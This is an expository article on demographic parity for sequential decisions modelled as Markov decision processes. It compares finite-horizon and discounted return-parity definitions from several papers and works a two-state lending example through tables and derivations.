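# Demographic parity in sequential decisions: from finite-horizon to discounted infinite-horizon returns

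## Groups, repeated decisions and the finite-horizon criterion

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people. It holds when different groups receive the same or nearly the same outcomes, for instance when a bank approves similar shares of each group's loan applications. The basic form covers a single decision, but lending, hiring and medical care usually involve more than one. A bank deals with the same customers repeatedly, and its earlier decisions partly determine their later finances. For a series of decisions, the criterion therefore compares the total benefit that an average member of each group receives over the series.

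### Parity for a single decision

Suppose a bank decides on loan applications from two groups, A and B. Demographic parity holds if the probability of approval is the same in both:

$$\Pr(\text{grant} \mid A) = \Pr(\text{grant} \mid B).$$

Demographic parity has several other names, including statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists these names and proves that the condition is equivalent to proportional representation, where each group's share of the approvals equals its share of the applications. If 80 of 100 applicants belong to A and 20 to B, and the bank approves half of each group, then B gets 10 of the 50 loans, or 20%, which is also its share of the applicants.

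*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines an approximate version of parity. A procedure satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε" if the two groups' distributions over outcomes are within ε of each other in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions. When the only outcomes are yes and no, this distance is the difference in approval rates, so ε = 0.05 allows approval rates of 50 percent in one group and 55 percent in the other.

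Dwork and colleagues did not think parity was enough to ensure fairness, even for one decision. A firm under pressure to interview enough minority candidates can invite weak ones and later use their results to justify neglecting the group. This is unfair even though the interview rates match. Parity constrains a group's average but not who within the group benefits, and the versions for repeated decisions have the same limitation.

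### Why one decision at a time is not enough

A different objection concerns what happens after the decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores, which rise with repayment and fall with default. The bank maximises profit with or without a fairness constraint, and they studied how each group's mean score changes after one round of lending. They proved that demographic parity can raise the disadvantaged group's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

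Liu and colleagues' simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 shows how the decline happens. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance $p$ of repayment satisfies $75p - 150(1-p) > 0$, that is, if $p$ exceeds two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even at $p = 0.8$, so without a parity constraint it lends only to applicants whose scores are expected to rise. Parity requires the bank to approve Black and white applicants at the same rate. Because Black applicants make up 18 percent of the simulated population, the common rate stays close to what is profitable among white applicants. To match that rate, the bank lends to Black applicants with such low scores that the group loses more points through defaults than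 it gains through repayments, and its mean score falls. When Liu and colleagues raised the bank's loss on a default to ten times its profit on a repayment, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone and parity no longer caused a decline.

So the harm depends on the bank's costs as well as on the constraint. The model covers a single round and assumes that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. Later papers tend to state the finding more broadly. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) describes it as a result about enforcing such constraints repeatedly. But even one round is enough to show that equal approval rates today are a poor guide to how the groups will fare later, so a criterion for repeated decisions has to account for how decisions change people's circumstances. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar,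 Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the attempts to write such criteria. It calls the kind based on a single snapshot static fairness and the rest long-term fairness.

### A model of repeated decisions

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$, the process is in some state $s$ and the decision-maker takes an action $a$. The action yields a reward $r_t(s,a)$, and the process moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$. The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters about a person's past. In the finite-horizon case, the process runs for $H$ steps, $t = 0, \dots, H-1$, and each run is called an episode.

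A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. It may change with the step (a bank might lend more strictly as the end approaches); a policy that stays the same throughout is stationary. The value function records what a policy is worth from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi_t(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{H-1} r_k(s_k,a_k) \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

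One computes it backwards, starting from $V^\pi_H = 0$ because no reward remains after the last step. The value at step $t$ is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state at step $t+1$.

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) split the state into two parts, $s = (z, x)$, where $z$ is the person's group and $x$ holds everything else that matters, such as a credit score. They assume that $z$ is observable and never changes during an episode. Each group has its own transition probabilities $P_z(x' \mid x, a)$ and its own distribution $\mu_z$ of starting states. The policy may depend on $z$ as well as on $x$, although Liu and colleagues note that separate lending thresholds for separate groups may face legal challenges.

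In their lending example, the state contains a credit score, which determines the chance $\xi(x)$ that the applicant repays, and the actions are to grant or reject the loan. After a loan, the score rises on repayment and falls on default in both groups. After a rejection, the score stays the same for an applicant from the advantaged group but falls with probability $\nu$ for one from the disadvantaged group. Rejection therefore harms the disadvantaged group more, because it can also weaken the applicant's next application.

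This example has two rewards. The decision-maker's reward, $l$, is the bank's expected profit on a loan, which is the interest times $\xi(x)$ minus the lost principal times $1-\xi(x)$. The people's reward, $r$, is 1 if the applicant gets the loan and 0 otherwise. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) had already separated the two. The policy maximises $l$, and parity concerns $r$. Without this separation, parity would require the groups to be equally profitable to the bank, which would not obviously benefit them.

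The criterion works with any $r$, but the choice of $r$ matters a good deal. If $r$ counts loans, a loan that ruins the borrower counts as much as one that helps, and the damage affects the sum only if a lower score later leads to fewer loans. A bank that approves every application gives both groups the same number of loans, however far their scores drift apart. Jabbari and Wang avoid this by constraining the states, limiting the difference between the groups' mean scores after the decisions. One can also keep the constraint on rewards and choose a people's reward that reflects the outcome of the loan.

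### The criterion of Satija and colleagues

The group return of group $z$ under policy $\pi$ is the people's reward that its members can expect over the whole episode, averaged over the group's own starting states:

$$J_z(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_z}\!\left[V^\pi_0\big((z,x)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(z, x_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $x_0$ follows $\mu_z$, actions follow $\pi$, and later states follow $P_z$. The policy satisfies parity in returns with tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$ if

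$$|J_i(\pi) - J_j(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pair of groups } i, j.$$

Satija and colleagues call this demographic fairness. The decision-maker then maximizes its own reward $l$ over the whole population, choosing only among policies that meet the condition. With more than two groups, it is enough to compare the highest group return with the lowest. A group's size affects the decision-maker's total reward but not the constraint.

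Satija and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, so each group's return lies between 0 and $H$, and so does the gap between groups. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $H$ or more therefore excludes no policy. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which extends the criterion to several tasks at once, accordingly takes $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $H$. If rewards go up to $R$, the upper limit becomes $RH$.

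Letting transition probabilities differ between groups extends the discounted-reward model of Wen and colleagues, which assumes that all groups share the same ones and differ in where they start. Under that assumption, a refusal cannot harm the disadvantaged group more than anyone else in the same position, so the model could not represent the lending example above. Both papers' models still assume that each person's process runs independently of everyone else's, so a loan to one applicant never uses up money that another needed. This assumption only loosely fits college admission with a limited number of places, which Satija and colleagues offer as a motivating case.

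Because the criterion limits a sum, a late benefit can make up for an early refusal. Stepwise criteria do not allow this. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires the decision to be independent of group membership at every step, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) limits the difference in the groups' expected utility at each step. If the gap in people's expected reward is at most $\omega$ at each step, the return gap is at most $H\omega$, so a stepwise limit implies a cumulative one. A cumulative limit does not imply a stepwise one. For example, a bank that lends only to group A for five years and only to group B for the next five has a return gap of zero but the largest possible gap in every year. An undiscounted sum gives early and late loans equal weight, so whether this pattern is acceptable depends on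 whether a loan in year eight is worth as much to people as one in year two.

The criterion also does not specify how the gap should be closed. Satija and colleagues list this among the limitations of their approach and illustrate it with a small grid in which two kinds of agents walk to a goal. One kind moves reliably and the other often slips, so the first arrives sooner. The best policy under the constraint sends the reliable agents on a slightly longer route, which makes the arrival times match but leaves the agents that slip no better off than before.

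### A running example

In a simple two-state model, people are in either good or poor credit, and half of each group starts in each state. The lender follows a fixed policy of granting a loan at each step to everyone in good credit and nobody in poor credit, so a person's reward per step is 1 in good credit and 0 in poor credit. In both groups, a person in good credit falls into poor credit with probability 0.1 at each step. The groups differ only in the probability that a person in poor credit recovers at each step, which is 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

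Let $g^A_t$ and $g^B_t$ be the shares in good credit at step $t$, which are also the groups' expected rewards at that step. Nine tenths of those in good credit stay there, and the recovering part of the rest joins them:

$$g^A_{t+1} = 0.9\,g^A_t + 0.3\,(1-g^A_t) = 0.3 + 0.6\,g^A_t, \qquad g^B_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.8\,g^B_t.$$

Group B starts at 0.5, and since 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.5, it stays there. Group A comes to rest where $g = 0.3 + 0.6g$, at 0.75. It starts 0.25 below that level, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 0.6, so $g^A_t = 0.75 - 0.25 \cdot 0.6^t$. The gap at step $t$ is

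$$g^A_t - g^B_t = 0.25 - 0.25 \cdot 0.6^t.$$

| Step $t$ | A in good credit | B in good credit | Gap at this step | Gap summed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.196 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.904 |
| 9 | 0.747 | 0.500 | 0.247 | 1.879 |

Someone who inspects the lender at step 0 finds perfect demographic parity: half of each group gets a loan, under a rule that never mentions groups. Over $H = 10$ steps the return gap is nevertheless

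$$\sum_{t=0}^{9} \left(0.25 - 0.25 \cdot 0.6^t\right) = 2.5 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.6^{10}}{0.4} \approx 1.88.$$

On average, a member of A receives about 6.88 loans and a member of B receives exactly 5. The policy therefore satisfies parity in returns with a tolerance of 2 but not with a tolerance of 1.

According to the value function, people who start in good credit can expect 8.12 loans in group A and 7.23 in group B, a difference of 0.89. For people who start in poor credit, the figures are 5.64 and 2.77, a difference of 2.87. The return gap is the average of the two differences, and most of it comes from the people whom the lender refuses at the outset.

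The return gap also depends heavily on how many steps are counted. From the tenth step on, each step adds almost exactly 0.25, so the same lender with the same customers has a gap of about 4.4 over 20 steps and 24.4 over 100. The gap will exceed any tolerance a regulator picks if the horizon is long enough, and it grows without limit if the lending has no last step.

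## Restating the criterion for discounted returns

When lending has no last step, the measure of benefit must stay finite, so the usual choice is the discounted return. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ below 1, so rewards in the distant future add almost nothing to the total. Demographic parity needs only a few changes to apply to discounted returns, but authors have made these changes differently, so the same lender can satisfy one published definition and fail another with the same tolerance.

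### From a finite sum to a discounted one

The discounted group return replaces the sum over $H$ steps with a weighted sum over all steps:

$$J_z(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_z}\!\left[V^\pi\big((z,x)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(z, x_t, a_t)\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum, called the effective horizon, takes the place of $H$. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If people's rewards are between 0 and $R$, a group's return is between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Parity in returns still requires the returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε, so a tolerance ε of $R/(1-\gamma)$ or more now excludes no policy.

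Each group keeps its own distribution $\mu_z$ of starting states and its own transition probabilities $P_z$. Neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities depend on the step any longer. Since there is no last step to count back from, the value function of a stationary policy now comes from an equation that refers to itself:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

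With finitely many states this is a system of linear equations, and it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

For group A of the running example, with γ = 0.9, the equations are

$$V_{\text{good}} = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V_{\text{good}} + 0.1\,V_{\text{poor}}), \qquad V_{\text{poor}} = 0.9\,(0.3\,V_{\text{good}} + 0.7\,V_{\text{poor}}).$$

In group A, the expected discounted return is 8.04 for people who start in good credit and 5.87 for people who start in poor credit. In group B, the values are 6.79 and 3.21. Half of each group starts in each state, so the group returns are 6.957 and 5.000, and the return gap is 1.957. This is close to the gap of 1.88 over ten undiscounted steps, as expected with an effective horizon of 10. A larger γ would widen the gap.

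*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) extends the finite-horizon definition to an infinite horizon and allows γ to equal 1. With γ = 1, the infinite sum does not converge if people keep collecting rewards forever. In the running example, both group returns would be infinite, so their difference would be undefined. The sum does converge if everyone reaches, in finite expected time, a state that they never leave and that gives no reward. An episode of fixed length is the simplest case, since no rewards follow step $H-1$. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* points out that classical results on undiscounted totals make a similar assumption, requiring the process to be "transient or absorbing". The simulations by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues stop after 1,000 or 10,000 steps,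 so γ = 1 would cause no problem there.

In an intermediate case, the gaps at each step have a finite sum, but the difference between the groups' undiscounted returns is undefined. Suppose that both groups have group A's transition probabilities, but one group starts entirely in good credit and the other entirely in poor credit. The gap at step $t$ is $0.6^t$, and the gaps add up to 2.5 over all steps. Each group's undiscounted return is infinite, so a definition that subtracts one return from the other can't be applied.

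### Normalised and unnormalised returns

Multiplying a discounted return by $1-\gamma$ gives the normalised return, which lies between 0 and $R$, the same range as the reward of a single step. If the people's reward is 1 for a loan and 0 otherwise, the normalised return is an average approval rate that gives more weight to early steps. In the running example, the normalised returns are 0.696 and 0.500. These weighted average approval rates differ by 0.196, or about 20 percentage points, which is easier to interpret than a difference of 1.957 discounted loans.

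The choice of scale makes no difference for exact parity, but it matters when the criterion allows a tolerance, because a limit of ε on the normalised gap is a limit of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the unnormalised gap. A normalised tolerance of 0.1 allows an unnormalised gap of one discounted loan when γ = 0.9 and of ten when γ = 0.99.

Wen and colleagues use the normalised scale. They state parity in terms of the discounted visitation distribution, which gives the share of discounted time that a group's members spend in each state and action:

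$$\lambda_z(x,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(x_t = x,\, a_t = a \mid z), \qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_z(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} \lambda_z(x,a)\, r(z,x,a).$$

A policy satisfies the paper's version of demographic parity if the average of the people's reward under $\lambda_z$ is the same for both groups. The paper adds the tolerance in a remark. The scale changes even within the paper, because the factor $1-\gamma$ appears in the definition but not in a later theorem about truncating the sum after $T$ steps.

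The scale of the returns also depends on whether steps are counted from 0 or 1. Satija and colleagues count from 1 and weight the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so even the first reward is multiplied by γ. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* does the same. Every return is then γ times what it would be if the count started at 0, and the gap in the running example drops from 1.957 to 1.761. With a tolerance of 1.9, the lender would meet the criterion if steps were counted from 1 but not if they were counted from 0.

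Published gaps are therefore hard to compare without knowing which convention each paper uses for returns. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, yet its experiments with simulated running robots report gaps of 166 to 589 for its own method. With rewards in that range, a discounted gap can reach 589 only if γ is above 0.998. More likely, the simulator's rewards exceed 1 or the gaps are differences in undiscounted returns over whole episodes.

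### Why stationary policies are enough

With an infinite horizon and a single discount factor, a bank loses nothing by using the same rule at every step, because both its return and the people's return depend on the policy only through the discounted visitation distributions $\lambda_z$.

Take any policy $\pi$, including one that changes over time or depends on a person's whole history, and define a stationary policy from its visitation distribution:

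$$\varphi(a \mid z,x) = \frac{\lambda_z(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} \lambda_z(x,a')}.$$

In each state, $\varphi$ chooses an action as often as $\pi$ does on average over discounted time. Let $d_z(x) = \sum_a \lambda_z(x,a)$ be the share of discounted time spent in state $x$. People are in a state either because they started there or because they have just moved there, so

$$d_z(x') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_z(x') + \gamma \sum_x d_z(x) \sum_a \varphi(a \mid z,x)\, P_z(x' \mid x,a).$$

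The time that people spend in each state under $\varphi$ also satisfies this equation. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so $\varphi$ and $\pi$ have the same visitation distribution. Each group's return and the bank's total discounted profit are therefore the same under both. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the result for a much wider class of state spaces.

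For example, suppose that applicants never change, and a bank lends only to group A for the first five steps and only to group B from then on. With γ = 0.9, group A's normalised return is $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$ and group B's is 0.59. The equivalent stationary policy approves each application from A with probability 0.41 and each application from B with probability 0.59. Each group and the bank get the same expected discounted totals under both policies, so the two are equivalent under the criterion, even though group B has to wait five steps for a first chance of a loan under the original policy and doesn't have to wait under the stationary one.

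The general theory of constrained MDPs, where a policy maximises one return subject to limits on others, leads to the same conclusion. Satija and colleagues contrast their problem with that theory, because parity compares returns from populations with different dynamics, whereas the usual constraint concerns a single return in a single environment. But the state includes the group, so one can put all the groups into one large MDP. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population, define a signed reward

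$$\tilde r\big((A,x),a\big) = \frac{r(A,x,a)}{p_A}, \qquad \tilde r\big((B,x),a\big) = -\frac{r(B,x,a)}{p_B}.$$

Its expected discounted total over the whole population equals $J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)$. Parity between two groups therefore amounts to two ordinary constraints, which keep this total at most ε and at least −ε. Wen and colleagues use the same step to write parity as a linear constraint. The contrast that Satija and colleagues draw still matters when a learner has to estimate each group's dynamics separately.

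For such problems, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are optimal even with countably infinitely many states. Wen and colleagues prove that the best fair policy sometimes has to randomise, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a bound on how much randomness is necessary. If at least one policy meets all $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy, which uses one per state. With two groups, that means at most two extra actions, however many states there are.

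All of this depends on the people's reward and the decision-maker's reward having the same discount factor, but the two factors can differ. A bank may discount profit at its rate of return, while borrowers discount loans according to how urgently they need the money. Feinberg and Shwartz give similar examples in *Mixed Criteria*, such as production costs that fall at unrelated rates and games in which each player has a separate discount factor.

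Suppose that each loan to group B costs the bank 1, that applicants never change, and that parity requires group B to have a normalised return of at least 0.5. The people's discount factor is 0.9 and the bank's is 0.5. The cheapest stationary policy approves half of B's applications at every step, at a normalised cost to the bank of 0.5. The bank could instead refuse everyone in B for six steps, approve 41 percent of applications at the seventh, and approve everyone from then on. Group B's normalised return would still be 0.5, but the bank's normalised cost would fall to about 0.011 because the bank discounts later losses so heavily. If the people's discount factor were lower than the bank's, the bank would approve B's applications at the beginning and refuse them later.

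The delaying policy belongs to a class of policies that may randomise and change during an initial period, then become stationary and deterministic. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that policies of this form are sufficient when the discount factors differ. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* provides an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while limiting another that has a different factor. When the objective itself adds up rewards with different factors, there may be no stationary policy close to the optimum, as *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows for finite sets of states and actions. Feinberg and Shwartz recover the standard theory by adding the step number to the state, which in effect lets the policy change with time again.

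The main published versions of parity avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for the bank and the borrowers, which assumes that both are equally patient.

### The published versions compared

The discounted criterion is older than the finite-horizon one. Wen and colleagues defined it in a 2019 preprint, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They used an undiscounted version with $T$ steps only for learning unknown dynamics. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, limited the unnormalised gap instead and named the condition return parity. They allow groups to differ in starting states, transition probabilities and rewards, and give each group its own policy, which is equivalent to using one policy that depends on the group. But they use the same reward for the objective and the constraint, so their version suits a recommender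 system that maximises users' satisfaction more than it suits a bank whose profit conflicts with its customers' interests.

Satija and colleagues wrote their 2023 definition for a finite horizon, then switched to discounting in the second half of the paper, where they train neural networks. Their exact method solves a linear program over all states, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. They adopted discounting to be consistent with other work on such problems, so they chose it because of the available algorithms and not because a loan is worth less to a borrower who gets it later.

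Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues made two further changes. They define a policy's return as an average over the stationary distribution, the distribution of states that the policy leaves unchanged, rather than over the starting states. If people begin in that distribution, their expected reward is the same at every step, so the normalised return is the long-run average reward. In the running example, this would make the normalised gap 0.25 for every γ, and the early steps, when the groups are still close together, would no longer count. Their definition of parity, however, requires the expected future reward to be nearly equal for members of different groups in the same state, without averaging over states.

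Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, proposed a third scale. They divide a group's discounted supply, such as the number of loans it receives, by its discounted demand, such as the number of applications it makes, and limit the difference between the groups' ratios. Their argument starts with a bank that receives applications from two groups, blue and red. At one step, 1 blue and 100 red applicants apply, and the bank refuses them all. At the next, 100 blue applicants and 1 red applicant apply, and the bank approves them all. The two groups' approval rates match at each step, but over both steps the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applications and only 1 of 101 red ones.

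Xu and colleagues argue that the definitions of Wen and colleagues and of Chi and colleagues give this bank a bias of zero, because they add up the per-step differences in approval rates. That is true if people's reward is their group's approval rate at each step. But both definitions can also be applied to individuals. If each group has 101 members and each member applies once, a blue member receives 100/101 of a loan on average and a red member 1/101, so the return gap is close to its maximum. The objection is therefore about how to model a population whose number of applicants changes.

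When everyone applies at every step, discounted demand per person is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the ratio of Xu and colleagues equals the normalised return. The two measures differ when one group applies less often. Suppose that members of group B apply half as often as members of A, with the same approval rate. The ratios are equal, but B's members receive half as many loans, so their returns are lower and parity in returns fails. Treating this as a disparity seems right if the bank's own refusals discouraged B's members from applying, and less so if they simply need fewer loans.

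The table applies each definition to the lender in the running example, with γ = 0.9 and time counted from 0.

| Definition | What it compares | Weight of the reward at step $t$ | Gap for the same lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Normalised group returns | $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ | 0.196 |
| Chi and colleagues | Group returns | $\gamma^t$ | 1.957 |
| Satija and colleagues, discounted version | Group returns | $\gamma^{t+1}$ | 1.761 |
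| Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues | Values in the same state | $\gamma^t$ | 1.258 in good credit, 2.655 in poor credit |
| Xu and colleagues | Ratios of supply to demand | $\gamma^t$ in both sums | 0.196 |

Valdrighi and colleagues sort earlier work into papers that add up the disparity over time and papers that use a discounted value function of disparity, and they put Satija and colleagues in the second group. This description leaves out that parity in returns adds up each group's rewards before taking the absolute difference, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For the bank that lends to A for five steps and then to B for ever, the normalised return gap is 0.18. Averaging the absolute gap at each step would give 1, since one group receives all the loans at every step.

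### Parity in each state and parity in returns

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues present their same-state condition as the definition of Satija and colleagues. It is a different requirement, and neither one implies the other. To see how they are related, let $s$ stand for everything in the state except the group, and let $V(s,z)$ be the expected discounted reward of a member of group $z$ who starts in $s$. State-wise parity requires $|V(s,0) - V(s,1)| \le \varepsilon$ in each state $s$. The difference between the group returns is

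$$J_0 - J_1 = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s,0) - \sum_s \mu_1(s)\,V(s,1).$$

Subtracting and adding $\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s,1)$, which is what group 0 would receive from its own starting states if it had group 1's values, gives

$$J_0 - J_1 = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\,\big[V(s,0) - V(s,1)\big] + \sum_s \big[\mu_0(s) - \mu_1(s)\big]\,V(s,1).$$

The sum containing $V(s,0) - V(s,1)$ measures how differently members of the two groups fare from the same state, and the sum containing $\mu_0(s) - \mu_1(s)$ measures the effect of starting in different states. State-wise parity limits only the first sum.

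In the running example both groups start in the same way, so the whole gap of 1.957, the average of 1.258 and 2.655, comes from the same-state part. Suppose instead that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B start in good credit. The gap rises to 3.68, of which 1.54 comes from the same-state part and 2.14 from the starting states. This split values the starting states by group B's prospects. If one uses group A's prospects instead, the same-state part is 2.38 and the starting states contribute 1.30. The total is the same, but a bank and its critics could each choose the split that suits them.

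State-wise parity can hold while returns differ greatly between groups, as an example from Chi and colleagues shows. There are two states, and nobody leaves the state they start in. Every action gives a reward of $c(1-\gamma)$ at each step in the first state and 0 in the second. Under any policy and for either group, the first state therefore has value $c(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = c$ and the second has value 0, so state-wise parity holds exactly. But if all of group 0 starts in the first state and all of group 1 in the second, the return gap is $c$, which can be as large as $R/(1-\gamma)$, the largest gap that the rewards allow. Chi and colleagues use the example to prove that some return gaps remain under every policy.

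The return gap can also be zero when the two groups are treated differently in the same state. For example, half of each group starts in each of two states that nobody leaves. At every step, a bank gives a loan to members of group 0 in the first state and members of group 1 in the second, and to nobody else. Both groups have a return of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the return gap is zero. But in each state one group gets every loan and the other gets none, so the same-state differences are as large as possible. They cancel in the average because they have opposite signs.

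When the groups start in different states, the two requirements can conflict. If the return gap is zero, the same-state part must offset the part due to starting states. If the latter has size δ, some state must have a gap of at least δ between members of different groups. A bank that favours good credit, and whose groups start with different credit, generally has to treat people in the same state differently to equalise returns. Someone who thinks equal circumstances call for equal treatment would see this as a reason to reject parity in returns. A defender of parity in returns would reply that the starting states often reflect past discrimination, which state-wise parity does not correct.

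A policy can satisfy both if everyone's expected reward is the same in every state. Wen and colleagues tested such a policy in a lending simulation, as a cautious baseline that needs no knowledge of how people's circumstances change. It approved everyone for loans with the same probability, regardless of credit. The bank's return was 10.00 under this policy, 10.40 under their method with a tolerance of 0.1, and 10.43 under a policy that ignored race and had no parity constraint. Compared with the unconstrained policy, the cautious policy lowered the return by 0.43, about 14 times the 0.03 reduction under their method. Wen and colleagues chose several of the simulation's parameters by hand, so the ratio is specific to their model.

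The method of Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues is closer to parity in returns than their definition suggests. They found that the groups' states often hardly overlap, which leaves few people to compare in the same state, so their algorithm matches people by rank. It compares someone near the bottom of one group's distribution with someone near the bottom of the other's, even if their credit scores are far apart. If the pairs cover both groups, the average difference in value across pairs equals the difference between the groups' average values. With the two states that nobody leaves, each pair would match a person whose state has value $c$ with one whose state has value zero, and the comparison would detect the whole gap that the same-state definition misses. However, the pairs come from the states people occupy under the policy, so the averages match the group returns only if people also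 start in those states in the same proportions.

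## Choosing the discount factor and the tolerance

Applying the discounted criterion requires choosing γ and ε, and a small change in either can decide whether a policy passes. With an unnormalised tolerance of 2, the same lender with the same customers in the running example passes at γ = 0.9, where the return gap is 1.957, but fails at γ = 0.91, where the gap is 2.23.

### How timing enters the gap

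Let $\delta_t$ be the signed gap at step $t$: group A's expected reward at that step minus group B's. The return gap is then

$$|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)| = \left|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right|.$$

Discounting shrinks later gaps, so they only partly cancel earlier gaps of the same size in the opposite direction. If each member of A gets a loan at step 0 and each member of B gets one at step 10, the undiscounted gap is 0. The discounted gap is $1-\gamma^{10}$, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the bank would have to give each member of B the equivalent of 2.87 loans at step 10 to make up for the delay. That much compensation is reasonable only if a loan loses most of its value over ten steps, as it might for someone trying to open a business.

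The choice of γ matters even more for gaps that start late and never close. A permanent gap of $c$ from step 50 onwards contributes $c\,\gamma^{50}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.05$c$ at γ = 0.9 and 60.5$c$ at γ = 0.99. Part of this difference arises because the effective horizon is ten times longer at 0.99, but the normalised figures, 0.005$c$ and 0.605$c$, still differ by a factor of more than 100.

The gap is temporary, however, in the earlier case where both groups have group A's transition probabilities but start in opposite states. It is $0.6^t$ at step $t$, so the return gap is $1/(1-0.6\gamma)$. The table compares this with the original running example, where the per-step gap settles at 0.25.

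| γ | Temporary gap, unnormalised | Temporary gap, normalised | Lasting gap, unnormalised | Lasting gap, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 0.217 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| 0.99 | 2.46 | 0.025 | 24.4 | 0.244 |
| 0.999 | 2.50 | 0.002 | 249 | 0.249 |

At γ = 0.9, the temporary gap is slightly larger than the lasting one on both scales. As γ approaches 1, the temporary gap tends to 2.5 on the unnormalised scale, but the lasting gap grows without bound, so a regulator who keeps the tolerance fixed while raising γ will eventually forbid every lasting gap, however small. On the normalised scale, the temporary gap tends to 0, so a regulator who keeps that tolerance fixed will eventually allow every temporary gap, however severe.

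### Converting a tolerance

The easiest way to set the tolerance is to choose an acceptable gap per step, $e$, and multiply it by the total weight of all steps. This gives $eH$ for a finite horizon and $e/(1-\gamma)$ for unnormalised discounted returns. An average gap of 0.05 per step corresponds to a tolerance of 5 when $H = 100$ or $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 0.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Using the 100-step tolerance of 5 with $\gamma = 0.9$ would allow a gap of half the largest possible return.

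Converted tolerances agree exactly only when the gap is the same at every step. With $H = 100$ and a tolerance of 5, a bank may approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other for any five steps, if it treats the groups equally at all other steps. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, it may do this for the first five steps, for 14 steps starting at step 100, or forever starting at step 299. With γ = 0.9 and the converted tolerance of 0.5, it may not do this at step 0, but it may do it forever starting at step 29.

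The two criteria also cover different periods. At γ = 0.99, about 37 percent of the total weight falls on step 100 and later, and a 100-step criterion gives those steps no weight.

### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

One way to choose γ is to treat it as a probability. If a customer stays with the bank after each step with probability γ and leaves with probability $1-\gamma$, the chance of still being a customer at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted total up to the customer's departure then equals the discounted return, and the average customer stays for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The same reasoning connects the discounted gap to the finite-horizon gaps:

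$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = \sum_{H=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1} \left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \delta_t\right).$$

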